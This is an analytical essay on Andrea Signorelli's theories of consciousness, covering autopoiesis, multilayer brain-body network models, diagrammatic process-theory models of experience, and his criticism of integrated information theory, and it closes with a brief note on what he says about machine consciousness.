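Autopoiesis, which Signorelli had used in 2018 to define human autonomy and reproduction, is a specific form of closure. An autopoietic system has a boundary and, inside it, a network of reactions that makes the system's components. The network must also build the boundary, and the boundary must keep the network going. A bacterium meets all the conditions. A virus has a boundary but no such network. A mitochondrion, the structure that supplies a cell with energy, has both but does not meet the last condition.

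Signorelli and Meling connect this to experience through the philosopher Evan Thompson's distinction between the living body, which a biologist can study, and the lived body, which a person experiences from within. They regard these as two aspects of one body, and argue that consciousness therefore requires a living body and cannot be reduced to states of neurons. Requiring a living body is a stricter condition than Signorelli set in 2018, when he thought a robot that repaired and copied itself would come close enough to autonomy and reproduction.

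Treating the two as aspects of one body avoids having to explain how one produces the other, but it leaves open why some living processes have an experienced side and others apparently do not. Bacteria are autopoietic, and few people think they are conscious. An anaesthetised monkey is as alive as an awake one, so being alive cannot explain the difference that the anaesthesia experiments measure. Signorelli and Meling propose that consciousness arises together with a particular combination of closed processes across brain, body and environment, but they would have to specify the combination to test this.

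### Layers of brain and body

In their 2022 review, Signorelli and colleagues looked for evidence on this in how organs interact with the brain. In one experiment they cite, the brain's response to a heartbeat just before a faint image appeared helped predict whether the person would see it. Breathing rhythms in mice are linked to brain oscillations, which may help distant areas communicate. Researchers have also found a network of brain regions whose activity is coupled to the stomach's slow rhythm.

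These findings show that the body influences the brain, and the heartbeat study ties that influence to conscious perception, but they do not show that the heart or stomach helps produce experience. Heart transplant patients, for example, wake up conscious even though the surgery cuts the nerves between heart and brain. The review does not claim that any single organ is essential, but it suggests that signals from the body may keep the brain from settling into an overly stable state.

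Their evidence from sleep is broader. In one study, the links among heart, breathing, brain, eye and muscle signals were strongest in wakefulness and light sleep, weaker in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and much weaker in deep sleep. This fits the idea that consciousness fades as the links between brain and body weaken, except that people tend to have their most vivid dreams in REM sleep. Some of the couplings the review describes are also stronger under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, which complicates the idea further. The authors write that brain-body couplings change in all unconscious states. That may be true, but a theory needs to specify the direction of the change.

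Their model is a multilayer network, a set of linked networks in which each layer represents a different kind of interaction. The layers build on the "principal layers" of Signorelli's 2018 interaction hypothesis but extend beyond the brain. A layer might contain an organ, such as the heart or stomach, and the brain regions that respond to it, or a chemical messenger and the cells it reaches. Links within a layer represent its internal activity, and links between layers represent the influence of one system on another.

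The method combines layers by merging the points they share. If a heart layer has three points, a stomach layer has four, and two brain regions belong to both, the combined network has 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 points. Each link keeps a colour showing the kind of interaction it represents.

The authors give each layer an angle between −90° and 90° that changes over time. Two layers interact when their angles have opposite signs and the sizes of the angles add up to at least 90°. For example, layers at 50° and −45° would interact, but layers at 50° and −30° would not. The combined layer takes the lower angle, so the original layers lose their independence. This expresses the idea that a conscious brain and body are hard to separate into parts. But the angle is a mathematical device, and the authors do not say what to measure in a heart or a brain to find it.

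The best support for using several layers comes from a model of the brain on psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms. The model combined anatomical connections, brain activity and the spread of serotonin, and it matched real recordings much worse when researchers disconnected the serotonin system. But all three layers were in the brain, so the result does not show that adding the heart or gut would help.

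In the review, Signorelli and colleagues predict that the basic layers will be easiest to identify when they are least connected, as in deep sleep, and that brief lapses of awareness in waking people happen when layers separate and return to their own rhythms. But they discuss two kinds of lapse with nearly opposite brain patterns. In one, brain activity closely follows the anatomical wiring, which they explain by layers separating. In the other, which people report as their mind going blank, activity is highly synchronised across the brain, which they explain by bodily layers becoming unusually dominant. A model that can be made to fit either pattern after the fact is hard to prove wrong, especially when researchers may choose the layers to suit whatever they are studying.

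A fairer test would fix the layers in advance, perhaps from recordings of deep sleep, and then check whether a model with heart and breathing signals predicts new recordings of waking brains better than a model of the brain alone. The recordings must be new because a model with more layers has more settings to adjust and will usually fit old data better whether or not the body matters. Signorelli and colleagues propose simulations of this general kind but leave them to future work.

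## Mathematical models of experience and the criticism of integrated information theory

In the multilayer model, Signorelli and his co-authors start from organs and brain regions and look for consciousness in how they interact. In two papers with Quanlong Wang, he instead takes experience as given, describes its structure mathematically and asks what follows. Both papers use process theories, the box-and-wire diagrams of Bob Coecke's group in Oxford.

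### How process theories work

In a process theory, a box stands for a process, and the wires entering and leaving it stand for the types of thing it takes in and gives out. A box for boiling might have a wire for cold water going in and one for hot water coming out. Signorelli's diagrams run from top to bottom.

Boxes combine in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, the output of one box becomes the input of the next, so the types must match. Applying g and then f is written f ∘ g. In parallel, two boxes run at the same time, which is written f ⊗ g. A plain wire is a process that changes nothing, and two crossing wires swap places.

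These rules define a symmetric monoidal category. It is a category because processes join in sequence, the grouping of three successive steps makes no difference, and every type has a process that leaves it alone. It is monoidal because processes can also run side by side, and symmetric because they can swap places, with a second swap restoring the original order. One consequence is this equation:

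(f ⊗ g) ∘ (h ⊗ k) = (f ∘ h) ⊗ (g ∘ k)

Suppose one cook chops (h) and then fries (f), while another peels (k) and then boils (g). The left side describes their work stage by stage and the right side describes it cook by cook, but both give the same diagram.

A logic circuit from *Reasoning about conscious experience with axiomatic and graphical mathematics* shows how calculation works. The wires carry 0 or 1, and the circuit computes (x AND NOT y) OR NOT (y AND z):

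1. A copying box splits the y wire in two, because the formula uses y twice.
2. On the left, NOT flips the first copy of y, and AND combines the result with x.
3. On the right, AND combines the second copy of y with z, and NOT flips the result.
4. OR combines the two sides.

If x and y are 1 and z is 0, the left side gives 0 and the right side gives 1, so the circuit gives 1. A rewriting rule replaces part of a diagram with an equivalent part. For example, two NOTs feeding an OR can replace an AND followed by a NOT, and the circuit still gives 1. Further rewriting removes x and shows that the circuit gives 0 only when y and z are both 1, which is hard to see in the original formula.

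The wires in a diagram carry bits only under some interpretations. An interpretation assigns a meaning to every wire and box. It is sound if everything provable with the diagrams is true under it, and complete if everything true under it is provable with the diagrams. Signorelli proposes that boxes can also stand for experiences. But the diagram rules also fit kitchens and circuits and will fit almost anything, so the fact that they fit experience is weak evidence about it. His case must therefore rest on the particular boxes and rewriting rules he chooses.

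### Experience before matter

*A Compositional Model of Consciousness based on Consciousness-Only*, by Signorelli, Wang and Ilyas Khan, starts from Yogacara, a Buddhist school that holds that nothing exists outside the consciousnesses of sentient beings. Yogacara distinguishes eight kinds of consciousness. Five belong to the senses, and the deepest is alaya, or "storehouse" consciousness, from which the others arise. The model covers only alaya, which has a perceiving side and a perceived side that contains the physical world and the body.

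The authors assume that experience is fundamental and that every experience depends on others. Red, for instance, would be a very different experience for someone who had never seen another colour. The mathematics reflects this dependence, since the rewriting rules define each basic box by what it does to the others.

The boxes and rules come from an extended version of the ZX-calculus, a diagram language that Coecke and Ross Duncan invented for quantum processes. Finite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which physicists use to describe simple quantum systems, represent the perceived side of alaya. The perceiving side is a translation from the diagrams of experience into those spaces.

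They test soundness by translating the diagrams into matrices and checking that equal diagrams always give equal matrices. This shows that the rules are consistent, but not that they describe experience. They offer a few suggestions about which box stands for which experience, but leave the rest to trained phenomenologists.

Starting from experience avoids the hard problem of consciousness, which is how physical processes could give rise to experience. It creates the reverse problem of how an objective world arises from experience, which the authors call the "dual problem". They have made little progress on it so far. They chose a quantum language for experience and quantum spaces for the physical world, so the two were similar from the start. They acknowledge that they have not recovered standard quantum mechanics.

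They also address the combination problem, which is the difficulty of explaining how the tiny experiences that panpsychists attribute even to particles could add up to one person's experience. In this model, every basic box is an experience, and joining boxes always produces another experience. They contrast this with IIT, in which single logic gates are not conscious and consciousness depends on combining them in the right way.

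But this solves the problem by stipulation. Suppose one person tastes coffee while a stranger in another city hears a bell. The boxes for these two experiences, placed side by side, form a single process in the mathematics, but nobody experiences both the taste and the sound.

### Privacy and unity in diagrams

*Reasoning about conscious experience with axiomatic and graphical mathematics*, which Signorelli wrote with Wang and Coecke, models an experience as unified only if its diagram cannot be redrawn as separate pieces. The coffee and the bell have no wire between them, so they do not form one experience.

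This model borrows its boxes from another quantum language, the ZW-calculus, and gives them new names. A "qualitative" process stands for what an experience is like, and a "subjective" process for its belonging to someone. A third process, "distinction", separates what is internal to a subject from what is external. The authors use these to prove that nobody can fully perceive another person's experience:

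1. Conscious perception combines qualitative, subjective and distinction processes.
2. Distinction creates a boundary between internal and external experience.
3. Qualitative processes can cross the boundary, but subjective ones cannot.
4. Another person's subjective process therefore cannot become part of one's own perception.

The proof is valid, but its third step is a postulate that already contains most of the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on how the two processes are named. If the process that crosses the boundary had been called "subjective" and the other one "qualitative", the same mathematics would have implied that subjectivity is public and qualities are private.

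| Feature of experience | How it enters the model | Does the model derive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external | A postulate makes distinction the boundary | No |
| Privacy | A postulate stops subjective processes at the boundary | Only in one short step |
| Unity | A definition equates it with a connected diagram | No |

Under another rule, an external subjective process can become internal after all, but with two extra distinctions. The authors take this to mean that people can learn about each other's experiences, for instance by talking, but that what the listener then has contains distinctions missing from the original. They conclude, following Francisco Varela, that experience may be personal but not strictly private. The rule was already part of the ZW-calculus, though they chose which of the calculus's rules to use.

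They call the model a "provisional proof of concept". They also deny that the ZW-calculus is a complete theory of consciousness, because that would mean there was nothing more to consciousness than to a qubit, the basic unit of quantum information. They suggest using detailed interviews about people's experiences to develop better boxes and rules. A model built that way would be much more convincing if it predicted something about experience that people had not already reported in the interviews.

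### What theories of consciousness try to explain

In 2021 Signorelli, Joanna Szczotka and Robert Prentner also published their classification of theories of consciousness. They compare theories by the kind of explanation each one offers, the tools it uses, and what it is trying to explain. A causal explanation accounts for an event by its history. A unifying explanation shows that two apparently different things are really the same or follow from one principle. IIT aims for a unifying explanation, since it identifies an experience with a cause-effect structure.

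The classification helps explain why theories of consciousness can coexist for so long. The global neuronal workspace theory is mostly about how information becomes available across the brain, and IIT is about why an experience feels as it does, so a success for one need not count against the other. Mudrik (2025) cites the classification when suggesting that researchers may not agree on an account because their theories explain different things. But when two theories predict different brain activity in the same experiment, at least one is wrong, even if they were meant to explain different things.

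### IIT and the existence of the body

Supporters of IIT complain that other theories explain behaviour and brain activity but leave out experience itself. Signorelli shares their main goal but objects to how they pursue it.

IIT starts from properties that its supporters attribute to every experience. An experience exists for its subject, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They turn each property into a requirement for physical systems. They then measure how much a system does as a whole that it would not do if it were cut into parts. Cea and Signorelli (2025) set out the formula in *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*. For a system's effect on its own future, it amounts to:

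φe = p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the probability of the system's next state when the system is intact, and q is the probability of that state after the cut. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, then with base-2 logarithms φe is 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. A similar calculation for the past gives φc. The smaller of the two is the system's integrated information, φs, and IIT uses the cut that makes the least difference.

According to IIT, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest φs is conscious. If a network in the brain scores 0.5 and the whole body scores 0.1, the network is conscious and the body is not. In IIT 4.0, the latest version, the body also does not "truly exist". Like tables and stars, it exists only in the experience of an observer.

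Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023) examine this claim in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*. IIT's supporters say that only experiences truly exist, which is a form of idealism. They also say that something exists independently of our own experience, which is a form of realism. The two claims appear to contradict each other, and Cea and colleagues reject three ways of reconciling them:

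- **Realism is only a working assumption.** A researcher may hold it loosely, but it is still a claim about what exists.
- **Unconscious things exist for an observer.** Unicorns exist in that sense too, and nobody would call that realism about unicorns.
- **Unconscious things exist in themselves, but people can never know what they are like.** IIT's supporters do claim to know, since they say that such things do not truly exist.

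The paper's solution is that the things existing independently of one person's experience are other experiences. This removes the contradiction but makes realism less useful. IIT's supporters adopted realism to explain the regularities of experience, and they reject solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, because it "explains nothing and predicts nothing". If two astronomers see the same star and the star does not exist outside their experience, their agreement still needs an explanation.

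In 2023 the three authors looked for a reading of IIT that left its principles intact, but by January 2025 Cea and Signorelli wanted to change those principles. They argue that the denial of the body rests on a confusion, because being conscious proves that one exists but not that only conscious things exist.

They propose that IIT's supporters drop the principle that only experience truly exists. The highest φs would then indicate which system is conscious, but not which systems exist. Anything with causal power would count as real, so the body would exist again. The equations would stay the same, and no measurement of φs could show whether the revision was right.

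IIT's supporters also use the idea of "ontological dust" to explain how unconscious things can exist. On this view, a stone may consist of tiny, indivisible and minimally conscious units. Cea and Signorelli reply that IIT calculates φs by dividing a system into at least two parts, which is impossible for an indivisible unit.

Cea and colleagues do not discuss a drawback of their own proposal. They say that IIT's account of free will depends on denying that neurons truly exist. On that account, a conscious decision can cause an action without competing with neurons, because neurons are not true causes. If neurons are real and have causal power, IIT's supporters need another explanation of what the decision adds.

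### Explaining experience without mechanisms

Signorelli led the conception of the 2026 paper with Cea and Prentner, so it is better evidence of his own views than the 2023 one, which Cea and Negro conceived. In the 2026 paper, Signorelli and colleagues argue that IIT's explanation runs in the wrong direction. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because the pole produces the shadow. Water's molecular structure explains its familiar properties because the molecules are what water really is. In both cases, the more basic thing explains the less basic one. IIT's supporters treat experience as more basic than anything physical, yet they explain it by a physical cause-effect structure.

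Supporters of IIT could reply that the comparison with water is unfair, because anyone can observe both water and H₂O from outside, whereas IIT links an inner experience to an outside description. Signorelli and colleagues consider this reply and answer that IIT's supporters still appeal to ordinary scientific identities to justify the one they propose. This shows an inconsistency in the supporters' defense of IIT, but not that explanations must always run from the more basic to the less basic, a question Signorelli and colleagues leave open.

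They also criticise IIT's starting point, the "five axioms extrapolated from the experience of a few theoreticians". They would rather interview many people in detail, look for what their experiences have in common and only then express the results mathematically. IIT's supporters say that introspection is only a beginning and a full explanation must go back and forth between experience and the physical system. This is a fair answer to the charge that they rely on introspection alone, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the axioms are irrefutable. If later evidence can correct the description of experience, it should also be able to correct the axioms.

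Signorelli and colleagues suggest three kinds of explanation that do not depend on taking a mechanism apart.

Mathematical explanations show that something must be so, or cannot be. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once in a single walk. Passing through a part of the city uses two bridges, one in and one out, so only the parts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges, but all four parts of Königsberg did. Signorelli and his co-authors present the privacy proof from the model with Wang and Coecke as a similar result about experience. But anyone could check Euler's premises by counting bridges, and there is no comparable way to check that experiences obey the ZW-calculus.

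Process-based explanations treat experience as something that happens, as Alfred North Whitehead did, rather than as a thing with fixed properties. Similarly, a list of the cars' properties at one instant doesn't describe a car crash, because a crash happens over time. Signorelli and his co-authors therefore want to study how experiences follow one another, whereas IIT analyses single moments.

**Autonomy-based explanations** concern how a living system as a whole limits what its parts can do. They build on the same tradition as autopoiesis. Pleasant or unpleasant feelings might help an organism keep itself alive by guiding its brain activity. On this view, asking what it is like to be alive is a better first question than asking what it is like to be conscious. This is the easiest of the three to connect with experiments, because researchers can measure how an organism regulates itself.

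Signorelli and his co-authors compare this approach to explaining football by its rules. The rules make the game possible and define what counts as a goal, but they do not cause anyone to score. Similarly, a theory could specify the constraints on an experience without explaining how neurons produce it. A critic could call this a description rather than an explanation, and they partly agree, often putting "explanation" in quotation marks. They accept that such an account would not by itself tell doctors how to bring a patient out of a coma. Work on mechanisms sometimes does give that kind of control, as when Signorelli's colleagues woke anaesthetised monkeys by stimulating the thalamus.

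The neurologist and IIT researcher Melanie Boly puts more weight on such practical progress. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (2026), Boly agrees that consciousness and cognition need different types of explanation, but says the field is moving towards "mechanistic predictions". Her main example is the Perturbational Complexity Index, which measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse and is moving towards clinical use. Cea and Signorelli accept that the index, which IIT inspired, gives the theory some initial support. But the index does not calculate φs, and a reliable test of whether a patient is conscious could be consistent with several theories.

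IIT's supporters have engaged with the criticism. Larissa Albantakis, Francesco Ellia and Matteo Grasso, who have all written papers developing IIT, commented on an early draft of the 2026 paper, and Jeremiah Hendren of the IIT Wiki offered clarifications during review.

The 2026 paper also indicates how Signorelli is developing these ideas. It cites *Phenomenology beyond phenomenality* ("Signorelli 2026a"), a chapter in a book on the scientific study of consciousness. For its programme of non-mechanistic explanation, it cites *The science of consciousness beyond neuroscience* ("Signorelli et al. 2025a"), a preprint he wrote with Prentner, Cea and others. The reference list also includes an Oxford doctoral thesis by Signorelli, *Compositional Models of Conscious Experience*, dated 2026. This suggests that his enrolment at Oxford led to a second thesis, though the entry does not prove that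 the university has awarded the degree.

### What Signorelli has written about machines since 2018

By January 2025 Signorelli was listing the Center for Philosophy of AI in Copenhagen as an address, but he writes little about AI in these papers and neither repeats nor withdraws the three paradoxes from 2018. The consciousness-only paper cites the 2018 article once, for the point that most cognitive activity happens through consciousness.

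Machines come up mainly as test cases for IIT. Cea and colleagues note that, according to the theory, even a photodiode, a light sensor, can be minimally conscious. They also mention conscious neuromorphic hardware, chips with brain-like circuits. They are uncomfortable with another implication of the theory, that if unconscious things do not truly exist, an engineer could build a conscious system from wires and logic gates that did not exist beforehand. They object to making something out of nothing, but this does not settle whether a machine could be conscious.

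In the 2026 paper, Signorelli, Cea and Prentner call it "arguably undesirable" to attribute consciousness to photodiodes or power grids, and suggest that a theory based on autonomy might avoid this. They write that a conscious agent would have to satisfy high-level rules about how its mechanisms are organised, but do not say whether a computer could.

Cea and Signorelli come closest to a general view in 2025, when they write that there are "compelling reasons" to think life and consciousness are deeply linked, citing Anil Seth's paper on conscious AI among other works. They use the link to argue against conscious particles, but do not say it is strict enough to rule out conscious machines.
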